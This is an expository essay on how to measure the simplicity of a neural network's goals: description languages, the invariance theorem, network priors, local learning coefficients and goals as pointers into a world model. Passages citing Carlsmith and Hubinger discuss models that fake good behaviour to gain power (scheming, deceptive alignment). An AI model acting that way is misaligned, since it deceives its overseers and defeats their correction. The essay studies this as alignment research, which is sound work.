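# Measuring the simplicity of an AI's goals in the network's own terms

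## Why the simplest goal depends on the language it is written in

A neural network that has learned a task by trial and error often behaves as if it were pursuing a goal, and people who need to predict or correct it want to know which goal. Several goals usually fit everything the network did in training. A common way to choose among them is to prefer the simplest, meaning the one with the shortest description, but the length of a description depends on the language it is written in. One proposal is to base that language on the network itself, using either its architecture and training procedure or the internal features it has learned. A goal would then count as simple if it could be described briefly in those terms. The proposal has no standard statement, and its parts are spread across algorithmic information theory, the study of why deep learning generalises, and AI alignment, the field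 that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend.

### What it is to attribute a goal

In reinforcement learning, a network tries out actions and a training program adjusts it towards the actions that earned reward. The result is a policy, a rule that maps what the network observes to what it does. The designers know which reward they trained on, but a different goal may better describe what the policy does in new situations. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left, dodges obstacles and collects a coin for a reward of 10. In their training levels, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran competently to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.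 *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication of this result and also a fix, which was to scatter the coins over the rightmost fifth of the level during training. Agents trained this way could then find coins anywhere in the level.

To say that the agent "wanted" the right-hand end is to prefer one explanation of its behaviour to others, and Langosco and colleagues give that preference a formal shape. They compare two accounts of a trajectory τ, the record of what the system did. On the first account the system is an agent that optimises some reward function R. On the other it is a mere device that runs a fixed policy. If the agent account makes the trajectory more probable, they treat the system as goal-directed and infer its goal by Bayes' rule:

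η(R | τ) ∝ p(τ | R) · η(R)

Here p(τ | R) is the probability that a system optimising R would produce the trajectory, and η(R) is the weight that R carries before anyone looks at the behaviour. On the training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" predict the same trajectories, so their likelihoods cancel and only η determines which goal is more probable. The definition allows any choice of η, but the customary choice gives more weight to simpler goals.

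Moving the coin separates those two goals but doesn't rule out others. The agent might have been heading for the tall wall at the end of the level, and Langosco and colleagues needed further experiments to favour "move right" over "move to the wall". They also found that the part of the network that picks actions and the part that estimates future reward had learned different proxies for the coin, so the network may not have a single goal.

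When several goals fit the training data equally well, the one a network learns depends on its inductive bias, which is whatever makes a learner favour some generalisations over others. Sterkenburg (2026) stresses in *Solomonoff Induction*, a chapter on an idealised theory of prediction, that every learning method has such a bias. Ordinary words reveal little about it. In a maze experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. In English, "the yellow thing" and "the diagonal line" are about equally short, so nobody could have predicted the result from the phrases.

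Some philosophers hold that the best overall interpretation of a system determines what the system wants, a view called interpretationism. If simplicity helps make an interpretation the best one, then the language used to measure simplicity helps determine the system's actual goal, and not only our guess about it.

### Kolmogorov complexity and the limit of the invariance theorem

A description language assigns each hypothesis a code, a string of binary digits whose length measures the hypothesis's complexity. The usual choice is a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x on the chosen machine. For example, a string of ten thousand 1s has low complexity because a one-line loop can print it. The results of ten thousand coin tosses almost always have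 a complexity of about ten thousand bits, because no program much shorter than the full list can output them.

No algorithm can compute K for every string. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that practitioners instead use an ordinary compression program such as gzip, which is another choice of language.

The definition seems to depend heavily on the machine. The standard reply is the invariance theorem: for any two universal machines there is a constant C such that

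|K₁(x) − K₂(x)| ≤ C for every x.

A programmer can turn the shortest Java program for x into a LISP program for x by writing a Java interpreter in LISP and appending the Java program to it. The LISP program is longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on x. The same argument works from LISP to Java, so the lengths of the shortest programs in the two languages differ by at most the length of the longer interpreter.

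The constant C is fixed only after the two machines are chosen. As x grows, the gap then becomes negligible next to K(x). But for a particular x, one can choose machines that make the gap as large as one likes. Sterkenburg notes in a footnote that the difference for a given sequence "can be literally anything".

Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* shows how much a string's complexity can depend on the choice of machine. If s is the result of a million coin tosses, the shortest program for s on an ordinary universal machine will almost certainly be about a million bits long. A second machine prints s if its input is the single digit 0. If its input begins with 1, it drops the 1 and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. This machine is also universal, since every program for the ordinary machine runs on it with one extra bit added, but on it s has a complexity of one bit. The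 invariance theorem still holds, with a constant of about a million bits.

The same trick works for goals, because for any goal, however contrived, some universal machine gives it a one-bit code. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) concede that someone inferring human preferences could pick a language in which the favoured account of a person is the string "0" and all its rivals are extremely long.

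Information theorists can accept this constant because they mostly study strings that grow. Grünwald and Vitányi call the theory "inherently asymptotic" and say that a statement of the form K(a) = b, which assigns a definite number to a definite object, is "not very meaningful". A goal is a definite object that does not get longer as the agent plays more levels, so the constant never shrinks relative to it. The theorem therefore does not support a claim that one goal is a few bits simpler than another.

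Restricting the choice to sensible languages may not settle which of two goals is simpler. It excludes a machine with a million coin tosses wired into it, and the interpreters between the remaining languages are short, which keeps the constants modest. But the difference in complexity between two goals can be modest too, and if the constant exceeds that difference, their order can still depend on the language. There is also no agreed test for which languages are sensible, and Armstrong and Mindermann describe what makes a language reasonable as a long-standing open problem.

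### Every probability distribution is also a code

Description lengths turn into probabilities by a simple rule, which also runs backwards:

L(x) = −log₂ P(x), or equally P(x) = 2^(−L(x)).

Something with probability 1/2 gets a code of 1 bit, and something with probability 1/64 gets a code of 6 bits. This works because short codes are scarce. If no code is the beginning of another, and L(x) is the length of the code for x, then the sum of 2^(−L(x)) over all the coded objects cannot exceed 1 (the Kraft inequality), just as probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Apart from rounding to whole bits, every distribution therefore yields a code and every such code yields a distribution. Sterkenburg concludes that "simple" is relative to a length function just as "probable" is relative to a distribution. Advising an interpreter to prefer simple goals therefore doesn't tell them which goals to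 prefer unless the advice also specifies the code.

A code that comes from a distribution P and a code that comes from a universal machine are related, though loosely. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* lists the bound

K(x) ≤ −log₂ P(x) + K(P),

which holds up to a constant, where K(P) is the cost of describing the distribution itself on the machine. An object that is probable under an easily described P cannot be very complex on the machine. The bound does not run the other way: an object can be wildly improbable under P and still have a short program. Even where a distribution and a machine agree on the broad picture, they may rank two particular goals differently.

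A small change in the description language can change which goal is simplest, as in this invented example with a layout borrowed from CoinRun. An agent has trained in a corridor with a coin always at the right-hand end. Two analysts want to infer its goal, and each uses a prior of 2^(−length), where length is the length of the goal's description. The first analyst uses a language designed for describing objects, in which "coin" is a basic word and positions must be spelled out. The second uses a language designed for describing places, in which "right end" is a basic term and "coin" must be defined.

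| Goal | Bits in language A | Prior weight in A | Bits in language B | Prior weight in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | 1 | 1/2 | 6 | 1/64 |
| Reach the right end | 6 | 1/64 | 1 | 1/2 |

The odds are 32 to 1 for the coin in language A and 32 to 1 against it in language B, so changing the notation shifts them by a factor of 1,024. Both analysts have watched the same agent on the same levels, applied Bayes' rule correctly, and preferred the simpler goal. Neither language contains anything as strange as Müller's wired-in coin tosses, and a constant of 5 bits is enough to account for the whole disagreement.

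### Different functions, and different readings of one function

The analysts can settle their dispute by putting the coin in the middle of the corridor and watching whether the agent runs past it. Suppose that an agent seeking the coin would run past it by mistake one time in ten, while an agent seeking the right-hand end would always run past it. Each run past the coin then divides the odds that the agent is seeking the coin by ten. The analyst with language A started at 32 to 1 in favour of the coin, and after two such runs is at about 3 to 1 against it.

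Evidence can do this because "reach the coin" and "reach the right end" are different functions from situations to actions, which agree on the training levels but differ elsewhere. We will call this *ambiguity of function*. Which function the training produced is a matter of fact, and a simplicity prior is a forecast of that fact for situations nobody has tested. The forecast matters most where testing is hard, for instance when the goals would lead to different actions only after the system is in use. More varied training can also remove the ambiguity. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels made the agent much better at pursuing it.

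The other kind, *ambiguity of reading*, remains wherever the coin is placed. Suppose that the agent runs right in every corridor anyone could build. An observer can split this behaviour into a goal and a procedure that turns goals into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann formalise the split as a planner–reward pair, in which the reward function represents the goal and the planner is the procedure. Different pairs can describe the same function. One has a reward for being at the right-hand end and a planner that pursues rewards competently. Another has a reward for staying away from the right-hand end and a planner that reliably chooses the worst available action. A third has zero reward everywhere and a planner that outputs "run right" whatever reward it receives. This last pair is degenerate because it reproduces the behaviour exactly but provides no useful information about goals.

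Armstrong and Mindermann distinguish the ambiguity between planner–reward pairs from better-known ambiguities in inferring rewards. Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, so that ambiguity is harmless. Others disappear when an observer watches an optimal agent in enough different environments. But even an observer who knows the complete policy can't determine which planner–reward pair is correct, and they argue that preferring low Kolmogorov complexity does not pick out the sensible pair.

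A prior over functions can help with ambiguity of function, where there are several functions to compare, but not with ambiguity of reading, where there is only one. Reducing ambiguity of reading requires information more detailed than behaviour, such as the algorithm the network uses to compute the function, or a standard for what makes a reading good.

### Müller's search for a natural machine

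Much of the trouble over language would go away if one universal machine, or one weighting of them all, were clearly the natural choice. Müller tried to find such a weighting within the theory of computation. In his own example, the machine with the million coin tosses wired in can imitate the ordinary machine with one extra bit of input, while the ordinary machine needs all million digits to imitate it. This asymmetry suggests that unnatural machines may in general be the ones that are hard to imitate.

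He turned the idea into a random walk among universal machines. After reading one random bit, a universal machine behaves like some machine, perhaps a different one. That machine reads another random bit, and so on, with the walk restricted to steps that lead to universal machines. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares would form a stationary distribution, and machines that others simulate easily would have large shares. The probability of a string could then be an average over all machines, weighted by those shares, and no one would have to pick a machine by hand.

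No stationary distribution exists. Müller proves this by building an infinite sequence of universal machines in which each machine Mᵢ leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^(−i). The chance of leaving the sequence shrinks so quickly that a walk starting at M₁ has a probability of at least 0.288 of following it forever. He likens M₁ to a computer virus because most of its inputs lead to slightly altered copies of itself. Some smaller collections of machines do have a stationary distribution, but choosing the collection reintroduces the arbitrariness.

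A second result is more fundamental. For any collection on which the method works, one can permute the outputs of all its machines by a computable rule, so that a program that used to print one string now prints another. The machines still imitate each other exactly as before, so the new collection qualifies equally well. Müller interprets the permutation as a renaming of the things that the strings describe. In his example, a physicist describing a box of gas may record the particles' positions first and then their velocities, or the reverse, and the complexity of the same state can differ between the two records.

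The corridor languages are related in this way, since language B is language A with the codes for two goals exchanged. No fact about how the languages translate into each other can be a reason to prefer A, because the same fact holds when the names A and B are swapped.

Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the dependence on a machine must fail. His theorems cover only his own construction; he extends the conclusion to other attempts by analogy and presents it as his opinion. Most later work still fixes an arbitrary universal machine and defines its quantities relative to it, as *Law without law* (2017) does. Müller's argument is persuasive against any method that uses only relations among machines, since those relations stay the same when the machines are renamed. But it doesn't apply to a method that also uses some fact that changes when the names are swapped. When the question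 is what goal a particular network has, the network is an obvious place to look for such a fact.

The network offers two candidates for the language. One is the training prior, the probability that the architecture, initialisation and training procedure give to each function or algorithm before the data come in. The rule L(x) = −log₂ P(x) turns these probabilities into code lengths. Researchers can partly measure this prior. Sterkenburg discusses work by Mingard and colleagues (2025), who set a network's parameters at random and studied how probable each function was as a result. The other candidate is the set of features the network has learned, which are patterns of activity that stand for something in its input or task. These features could serve as the basic words of a language, and a goal would be simple if it took few of them to write. A network with a feature for coins but none for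 position would then supply something like language A.

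## Measuring simplicity by the prior that architecture and training impose

A network with random parameters computes some function of its inputs. If the parameters are drawn many times, a few functions appear often, while most never appear. These frequencies define a code in which the most frequent functions have the shortest descriptions.

Interpreters don't choose this code. Engineers chose the architecture for accuracy or speed, without any view about which goals should count as simple, and once they have built the network anyone can count the frequencies. The same bias may also help explain why the network has its goal. If the coin and the right-hand end fit the training levels equally well, something about the network or its training must have favored one over the other. An interpreter who measures simplicity by the prior is therefore using a plausible cause of the network's goal, whereas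 a universal Turing machine played no part in producing that goal.

The two analysts with the corridor could settle their argument by drawing random parameters until they have, say, 1,000 networks that reach the coin in every training corridor. They would then move the coin to the middle and count how many networks stop at it and how many run past it to the right-hand end. If 100 stopped and 900 ran past, the odds against the coin would be 9 to 1, a difference of about 3.2 bits. Neither analyst would have to decide whether "coin" or "right end" is a basic word. Müller's renaming argument does not apply here, because the same 900 networks run past the coin whatever the analysts call it.

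### Counting the parameters an algorithm uses

Carlsmith reaches a similar position in *Scheming AIs*, a report on whether training might produce models that fake good behaviour in order to gain power. Some arguments that it would are based on simplicity, and he complains that they are often vague about what simplicity means. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, measures it by how long the program would be if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity. His alternative is parameter simplicity, which depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm.

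He prefers the second measure partly because it avoids the rewriting step, which requires choosing a programming language. He isn't convinced that the constant this choice introduces is too small to matter. He also doesn't want to assume what he calls simplicity realism, the view that simplicity is an objective quantity that all the usual measures track imperfectly.

Carlsmith's other reason is that training should tend to favour algorithms that need fewer parameters, because parameters are limited and such algorithms leave more of them for other work that earns reward. He finds this the most compelling account of why simplicity would matter at all. Python programs do not take up space inside the network, so this argument supports re-writing simplicity only to the extent that algorithms with short programs also happen to need few parameters.

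He leaves open how to count the parameters an algorithm uses. One possible measure is the frequency of a function among random networks, but it can give a different answer. Suppose a toy network has 20 on/off switches for parameters, each set by a coin toss. One function needs five particular switches in particular positions, and the rest have no effect on it, so it appears with probability 2^(−5) and has a code of 5 bits, one for each parameter it uses. A second function needs eight switches, but sixteen different patterns of those eight produce it. Each pattern has probability 2^(−8), so together they have probability 2^(−4), which gives a code of 4 bits. The second function is more common even though it uses more parameters, because frequency adds up all the ways of implementing a function, while parameter simplicity applies to only one.

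### The probability of a function under random parameters

The exact definition comes from Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*. Let Θ stand for all the parameters, P_par(Θ) for the distribution from which the programmer draws their starting values, and N(Θ) for the function that the network computes with them. Then

P(f) = ∫ 1[N(Θ) = f] · P_par(Θ) dΘ,

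where the bracketed term is 1 if the network computes f and 0 if it doesn't. The cost of f in the network's own terms is −log₂ P(f) bits. This covers the architecture and the initialisation but leaves out the training procedure, so it is the whole training prior only if training adds little bias of its own.

Write P(f | S) for the probability of f after training on data S. If the network must fit every example, Bayes' rule excludes any function that fails to. For two functions f and g that both fit, the likelihoods cancel, as they did for Langosco and colleagues' two goals, which leaves

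P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g).

The data eliminate some functions but don't change the odds between those that survive. If f has a complexity of 20 bits, g has a complexity of 26, and both survive, then f is 64 times as probable as g both before and after training.

However, a goal usually covers more than one function. Agents can reach a coin by different routes and make different mistakes along the way, so the probability of "reach the coin" is the sum of the probabilities of all the functions that count as pursuing it. A goal can therefore be probable even if each of its functions is improbable, as long as there are enough of them. Sampling random parameters doesn't determine which functions belong in the sum, so someone has to decide that separately.

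For the perceptron, a very small network, a proof can replace the counting. A perceptron multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs 1 if the total is positive. If it has n inputs that are each 0 or 1, there are 2^n possible input patterns. *Neural Networks Are a priori Biased Towards Boolean Functions with Low Entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that the number t of patterns for which a random perceptron outputs 1 is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 2^n − 1, as long as each weight is as likely to be negative as positive. The proof fixes the sizes of the weights and varies only their signs. All choices of signs are equally likely, and each gives a different t, whatever the sizes. With two weights of sizes 3 and 1, for example, the four choices give t = 3, 2, 1 and 0.

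With seven inputs, each value of t therefore has probability 1/128. Only the function that always outputs 0 has t = 0, so it takes 7 bits to specify. Seven functions that a perceptron can compute have t = 1, and they share the same 1/128, so each takes about 9.8 bits on average. Far more functions have values of t near the middle, so each of those takes many more bits. A perceptron can't compute some functions at all. For example, "exactly one of these two inputs is on" is a short phrase in English, but no perceptron can compute it, so its P(f) is 0 and it would take infinitely many bits.

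Larger networks have no such formula, so researchers use a relative of the earlier bound on K(x), P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)+b), where K(f) is now a computable approximation, and a and b depend on the network. This bound works well in small experiments. But Mingard, Skalse and colleagues point out that it has a rigorous proof only for true Kolmogorov complexity, and only when that complexity is large. They add that the bound depends mainly on the function and only weakly on the network, so it may miss differences between architectures. An interpreter would hope to capture those differences by using the network's own language.

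### What happens when the bias is weaker

Evidence that networks are biased towards simple functions doesn't by itself show that this bias determines what they learn. Testing that requires changing the bias while keeping everything else the same. Mingard and colleagues did this with networks whose neurons use the tanh function, which squashes any number into the range from −1 to 1. In these networks, the bias weakens as the spread of the random starting weights, σw, grows, so they compared networks with σw = 1 and σw = 8.

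Their networks had ten layers of 40 neurons and seven on/off inputs. A function is then a list of 128 outputs, one for each input pattern, so there are 2^128 possible functions, about 3 × 10^38. They measured a function's complexity by applying a Lempel–Ziv method to its list of outputs, which looks for repetition as file-compression programs do. They drew 10^8 random sets of parameters to estimate the prior, then trained networks on 64 of the patterns until the networks made no errors on them, and tested the networks on the other 64.

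About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set perfectly. A learner that picks one of them at random does no better on the test patterns than guessing. The networks with σw = 1 did much better than that when the target function was simple, and the function they learned most often was typically even simpler than the target. The networks with σw = 8 typically learned functions more complex than the target and made many more errors on simple targets. Both kinds did badly when the target was very complex. In a variant with 100 training patterns and 10,000 trained networks, a complexity of about 70 separated the functions learned by the two kinds of network, with essentially no overlap.

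The σw = 8 networks were still strongly biased toward simple functions, the simplest of which were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function (roughly 2^(−45) compared with 2^(−128)). But complex functions were still more likely overall, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of complexity. If the probability of each function halves with each bit, the two effects cancel and every level of complexity is about equally likely, which is close to what was measured at σw = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), where K is the complexity in bits, then going from a complexity of 20 to one of 120 multiplies the total probability by 2^20, or about a million. The same arithmetic would apply to goals, so a modest preference for simple ones doesn't guarantee a simple result if complex ones are much more numerous.

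Changing one initial setting changed both the prior and what the networks learned from the same data. This matters for the proposal because it supports the claim that the prior is a cause of the outcome. It also means that two networks with the same wiring can have different languages if they start with different weights.

In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee called the setting "extremely unrealistic" and said that nobody uses such a network. Mingard and colleagues replied that nothing fundamental changes in bigger networks, that calculations for infinitely wide ones give very similar results, and that their small network can compute all 2^128 functions and so could easily overfit. They also trained networks on the standard image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. A larger σw again made performance on new images worse, though these systems were too big for them to calculate the likelihoods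 directly. The reply seems to me to adequately defend the claim about generalisation. Applying that claim to goals requires a larger step, because a function that labels 128 patterns or recognises handwritten digits does not pursue goals.

### Activation functions and other sources of bias

The activation function, which each neuron applies to its total input, also shapes the prior. With ReLU, a common choice that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, Mingard and colleagues found that changing σw barely affected the bias. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) used an automated search for new activation functions. Each candidate was a chain of straight segments through about 50 adjustable points. They repeatedly trained a fresh network with the candidate, then adjusted the points to improve performance on data the network had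 not seen.

Searching for better activation functions improved image classification very little. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GeLU, a widely used smoothed version of ReLU. When it started from zero, it found wavy functions unlike any standard choice, and these performed about as well. The new activation functions clearly beat ReLU when networks had to output the class as a number for the same images, so that a picture of a seven should produce the value 7, and the networks that used them computed more complex functions. On 16 datasets of tabular data, such as dates and categories, ordinary networks generally did worse than decision trees, and learned activation functions closed the gap.

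Simplicity bias therefore suits some tasks better than others. This doesn't undermine the proposal as a way to describe a network's goals, since an interpreter wants to know which functions this network is biased towards, whether or not they are the right ones. A bigger problem is that Teney and colleagues found networks with the same measured complexity but different accuracy on one set of images, and concluded that complexity is only one dimension of a network's bias. The measure −log₂ P(f) includes every dimension, so a function can have a low value for reasons unrelated to simplicity in the ordinary sense. A critic could therefore object that "simple" here only means "probable".

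Teney and colleagues also studied shortcut learning, in which a network relies on an easy clue instead of the one its designers intended. Different activation functions led the networks to rely on different features of the same images. Langosco and colleagues' agent faced a similar choice between features and went for the yellow gem over the red diagonal line. A different activation function might have reversed that choice, even though activation functions have no obvious connection to colour or shape.

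### The local learning coefficient

P(f) combines all parameter settings that compute f, whatever algorithm they use, so it can't help with ambiguity of reading. Singular learning theory treats regions of parameter space separately. Sumio Watanabe developed this branch of statistics for models in which many parameter settings make the same predictions.

The local learning coefficient is defined at a setting of the parameters that fits the data as well as possible. The nearby settings whose error is larger by at most a small amount ε fill some volume. As ε shrinks, this volume shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

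| Extra error near the best setting | Volume with extra error at most ε | λ |
|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | proportional to ε | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ has no effect) | proportional to ε^(1/2) | 1/2 |
| w₁⁴ (w₂ has no effect) | proportional to ε^(1/4) | 1/4 |

In the first row, both parameters have to be right, and each contributes 1/2. In the second, only w₁ matters. In the third, w₁ matters less, because the error stays tiny until it has moved some distance. So λ behaves like half the number of parameters a solution uses, except that those it uses loosely count for less. It is a reasonable candidate for the measure that Carlsmith's parameter simplicity lacks.

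Watanabe's free energy formula connects λ to probability. As Murfet and Troiani (2025), in *Programs as Singularities*, present it, the free energy of a small region around a solution is

F = nL + λ log n,

plus smaller terms. Here n is the number of training examples, L is the average loss (the penalty per example for assigning low probability to the correct answer), and the logarithm is the natural one. After n examples, Bayes' rule gives the region a probability proportional to e^(−F), so lower free energy is better. The first term rewards fit and grows in proportion to n. The second penalises complexity and grows much more slowly.

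Suppose, for illustration, that two solutions have equal loss after a million examples, but one has λ = 10 and the other has λ = 15. The natural logarithm of 1,000,000 is about 13.8, so their free energies differ by 5 × 13.8, or about 69 nats (100 bits). The odds in favour of the first solution are then e^69, or about 10^30, to 1.

The first solution's 69-nat advantage assumes that the two losses are equal. Spread over a million examples, 69 nats come to 0.000069 per example, so the second solution is favored if its loss is lower by more than that. If its loss is lower by 0.0001 per example, for instance, it gains 100 nats from the first term and loses 69 from the second, a net advantage of 31. After only 10,000 examples, the same difference in loss would be worth 1 nat against a complexity penalty of 46, and the first solution would be favored by 45. The two solutions are equally favored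 at about 670,000 examples. Murfet and Troiani describe such transitions in general terms, with a simpler solution that fits slightly less well able to dominate for small or moderate n but not once n is large enough.

For goals, this means that λ matters only when the losses are nearly tied. "Reach the coin" and "reach the right end" tie if the coin is at the right-hand end of every training level. If it is somewhere else in even a small share of the levels, the difference in loss outweighs the difference in λ once n is large enough. Small differences in λ are also unreliable. Murfet and Troiani warn that the lower-order terms, of order log log n or constant, may play a significant role. At a million examples, log log n is about 2.6, so a gap in λ of less than about 0.2 has less effect than a single term of that size.

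λ doesn't depend on the starting weights either. As long as their distribution is smooth and positive, changing it can scale the volumes by a limited factor but can't change the exponent. A given solution would therefore have the same λ whether its programmer used σw = 1 or σw = 8, although this choice had a large effect on what Mingard and colleagues' networks learned. That effect must come from the terms that do not grow with n. The invariance theorem has the same weakness, since the constant it leaves unspecified may determine the result in a real case.

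### From λ to description length

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) relates λ to the length of a message. A sender wants to transmit a dataset to a receiver, and both know a network's architecture. The sender first specifies values for the network's parameters, then sends the data in a code based on the resulting network's predictions. Parameters that predict the data better make the second part shorter but may take more bits to specify.

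The length of its name depends on volume. If a fraction 1/1,024 of parameter space makes predictions that are close enough to the chosen ones, then 10 bits will name them. A hypothesis that fills more of the space gets a shorter name because the sender can specify its parameters less precisely. Urdshals and colleagues describe such hypotheses as "simpler according to the model's own implicit bias", which comes close to stating the proposal. They prove that the message exceeds the shortest possible average length by

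λ log n − (m − 1) log log n,

plus a bounded term, where m is a second whole number that describes the shape of the region. The proof assumes independent examples and a network that can match the true source of the data exactly. The leading term is the complexity penalty in the free energy. In the invented case above, naming the solution with λ = 10 takes about 199 bits and naming the one with λ = 15 takes about 299.

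To test the connection, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia, a family of transformer language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. They compressed models from different stages of training, for example by storing each parameter with fewer digits, and measured how far each could be compressed before its loss rose by a set amount. Models with higher estimates of λ were harder to compress. For the method that stores fewer digits, the relation was close to a straight line over much of training. Nobody knows the true λ of a large transformer, so the compression results are useful as an independent check on the estimates. However, λ and compressibility both describe a whole model and don't give the length of a goal inside it.

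Murfet and Troiani examine how λ relates to an algorithm's internal structure. They take programs for a universal Turing machine and let the machine misread each instruction with a small probability, which turns a discrete set of programs into a continuous space with a λ at each program. Two programs that compute the same function can have different values of λ, so Bayes' rule applied to the parameters can favour one over the other even though they behave identically. A program that corrects its own errors, for example, tolerates many misreadings, which puts an upper limit on its λ. They also work through a small machine that checks whether a string contains the letter A. Of the 30 directions in which its code can change slightly, only four affect its output to leading order.

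The choice of universal machine matters here too. Murfet and Troiani say that different machines give different geometries, and they doubt that any single geometry belongs to a program by itself. They imagine a machine that recognises part of a program and looks up the answer in a table instead of running that part, so the geometry does not reflect the skipped part's structure. This machine resembles Müller's, which has the million coin tosses wired in. Murfet and Troiani think a program's structure lies in the process that executes it and cannot be determined from the code alone.

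A neural network's parameters have meaning only within the architecture that uses them, and that architecture also executes them, so an interpreter doesn't have to choose a separate machine. But Murfet and Troiani prove their results for noisy Turing machines and only hypothesize that they extend to neural networks.

### Whether gradient descent follows the prior

Both P(f) and the free energy describe an ideal learner that weighs every setting of the parameters by Bayes' rule. Real networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which starts from one random setting and repeatedly adjusts it to reduce the loss on small batches of examples. The prior helps determine a network's goal only if this process tends to reach the solutions the ideal learner would favor.

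There is some evidence that the prior predicts which functions training finds. Mingard and colleagues cite a 2021 comparison by an overlapping group of researchers as showing that the prior's predictions agree "to first order" with the results of training for many datasets and architectures. In their own seven-input system, Mingard and colleagues multiplied the measured prior by an estimate of how well functions of each complexity fit the data. The result closely resembled the spread of complexities across 1,000 training runs, for both values of σw. Teney and colleagues add that studies of untrained networks can explain the simplicity bias by architecture alone, although many researchers had attributed it to gradient descent.

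First-order agreement may still be too coarse to separate two goals. The probabilities in the seven-input system vary over some 38 powers of ten, so a prediction that is wrong by a factor of ten looks excellent on that scale. The same error would reverse the 9-to-1 odds in the corridor. Mingard and colleagues also accept that gradient descent may add biases of its own. They think gradient descent probably helps networks learn features, and that much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 comes from such biases, beyond the simplicity present at the start. Carlsmith declines to assume that training selects a model with probability proportional to its simplicity.

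The order of training is a further difficulty, because Bayes' rule ignores the order of the training examples while gradient descent processes them in sequence. An agent that spends its first thousand levels learning to run right might keep the habit when later levels reward something slightly different, while an agent trained on the same levels in reverse order might never acquire it. The two agents would then have different goals despite having the same architecture, prior and data.

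Carlsmith gives an example of what follows if we ignore the path that training takes. Suppose that training selects strongly for simple goals, and that "maximise hydrogen" is the simplest long-term goal for a model that understands the world well. A model trained only to collect gold coins should then end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, even though hydrogen never mattered in its training. Carlsmith is sceptical of such predictions, partly because he doubts that the path can be ignored. He suggests that goals that were prominent during training might also be easier for the network to adopt. If so, how easy a goal is to adopt would depend on the training history, and could not be calculated from the initial prior alone.

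One could repair the definition by counting complete training runs. If every run used the examples in their actual order, the probability of a function would be the share of runs that end with the network computing it. This would include every bias of the training procedure and reflect what caused the goal. But it would no longer be a prior, because it would already depend on the training data, and it would require training the same network many times. Mingard and colleagues could do 1,000 runs for each target because their network was tiny.

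Estimating P(f) is hardly easier for large models. With 10^8 random draws, researchers can expect to see only functions with a probability of at least about 10^(−8), or a −log2 P(f) of at most about 27 bits. Random parameters would produce a working language model too rarely for sampling to detect. Researchers can estimate λ for models with billions of parameters, but those estimates are approximations, the true values are unknown, and the theory behind them assumes independent examples. Reinforcement learning breaks that assumption because an agent's actions determine what it sees next.

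Large models also rarely acquire their goals starting from random parameters. Developers first train a network to predict text, then train it further to behave in particular ways. By the time the second stage begins, the network may already represent coins, positions and much else. So how often random parameters produce a goal is weak evidence of how much the network has to change to adopt it.

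## Measuring a goal by what it costs a pretrained network to adopt it

A goal's complexity can be defined as whatever further training must add for a pretrained network to adopt the goal. This definition takes account of what the network already represents.

Algorithmic information theory has a quantity of this kind. The conditional Kolmogorov complexity of x given y, written K(x | y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it can read y for free:

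K(x | y) = min { length(p) : U(p, y) = x },

where U is the universal machine. Printing ten thousand coin tosses takes only a few bits if the program can read a copy of them. In the corridor example, the analyst with language B charged 6 bits for the coin because "coin" had to be defined. If the agent's network already tracks both coins and positions, neither definition costs anything, and what remains is the cost of selecting one and acting on it.

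Carlsmith distinguishes representing a concept, which a pretrained network already does, from the two steps still needed to make that concept a goal. A network represents a concept if some pattern in its activity tracks that concept. The network must then point to the concept, which means picking it out from all the others it represents. The concept must also guide action, which Carlsmith calls repurposing it for goal pursuit. A language model trained on thousands of detective stories represents murder in great detail, but that does not make it try to commit murder.

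### A goal as a pointer into the world model

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) divides a trained model into three parts: a world model, which contains its knowledge; an optimisation procedure, which finds ways to reach a goal; and an objective, which is the goal itself. The model's complexity is roughly the sum of the complexities of these parts. A capable model needs much the same knowledge and planning ability whatever its goal, so Hubinger treats the first two terms as equal across candidate models and compares only the complexity of their objectives. He doesn't expect real models to divide this neatly, but he thinks conclusions drawn from this simplified picture will generalise.

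In Hubinger's account of training, an agent first learns crude proxies, such as a coin detector wired to its actions. Its world model also improves, because planning a route to a coin requires knowing what coins are and where they turn up. Eventually the world model represents coins better than the detector does, and gradient descent can raise the score by replacing the detector with a pointer to that representation. Hubinger expects this to happen gradually, as a new circuit that draws on the world model outperforms the old proxies and replaces them.

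A pointer can be much shorter than a detector because it reuses knowledge the network already has, but it still has to be specified. Hubinger compares a pointer to a duckling's rule of following the first thing it sees. That rule is short and usually leads to the mother, but a duckling raised by people will follow a person. A rule that finds the mother in every case needs more facts. A model trained to follow instructions might acquire a pointer to whatever a certain person says, whatever the head of the company says, or whatever is stored on a certain computer. As long as these coincide in training, we can't tell from the model's behaviour which pointer it has, so ambiguity of function applies to pointers too.

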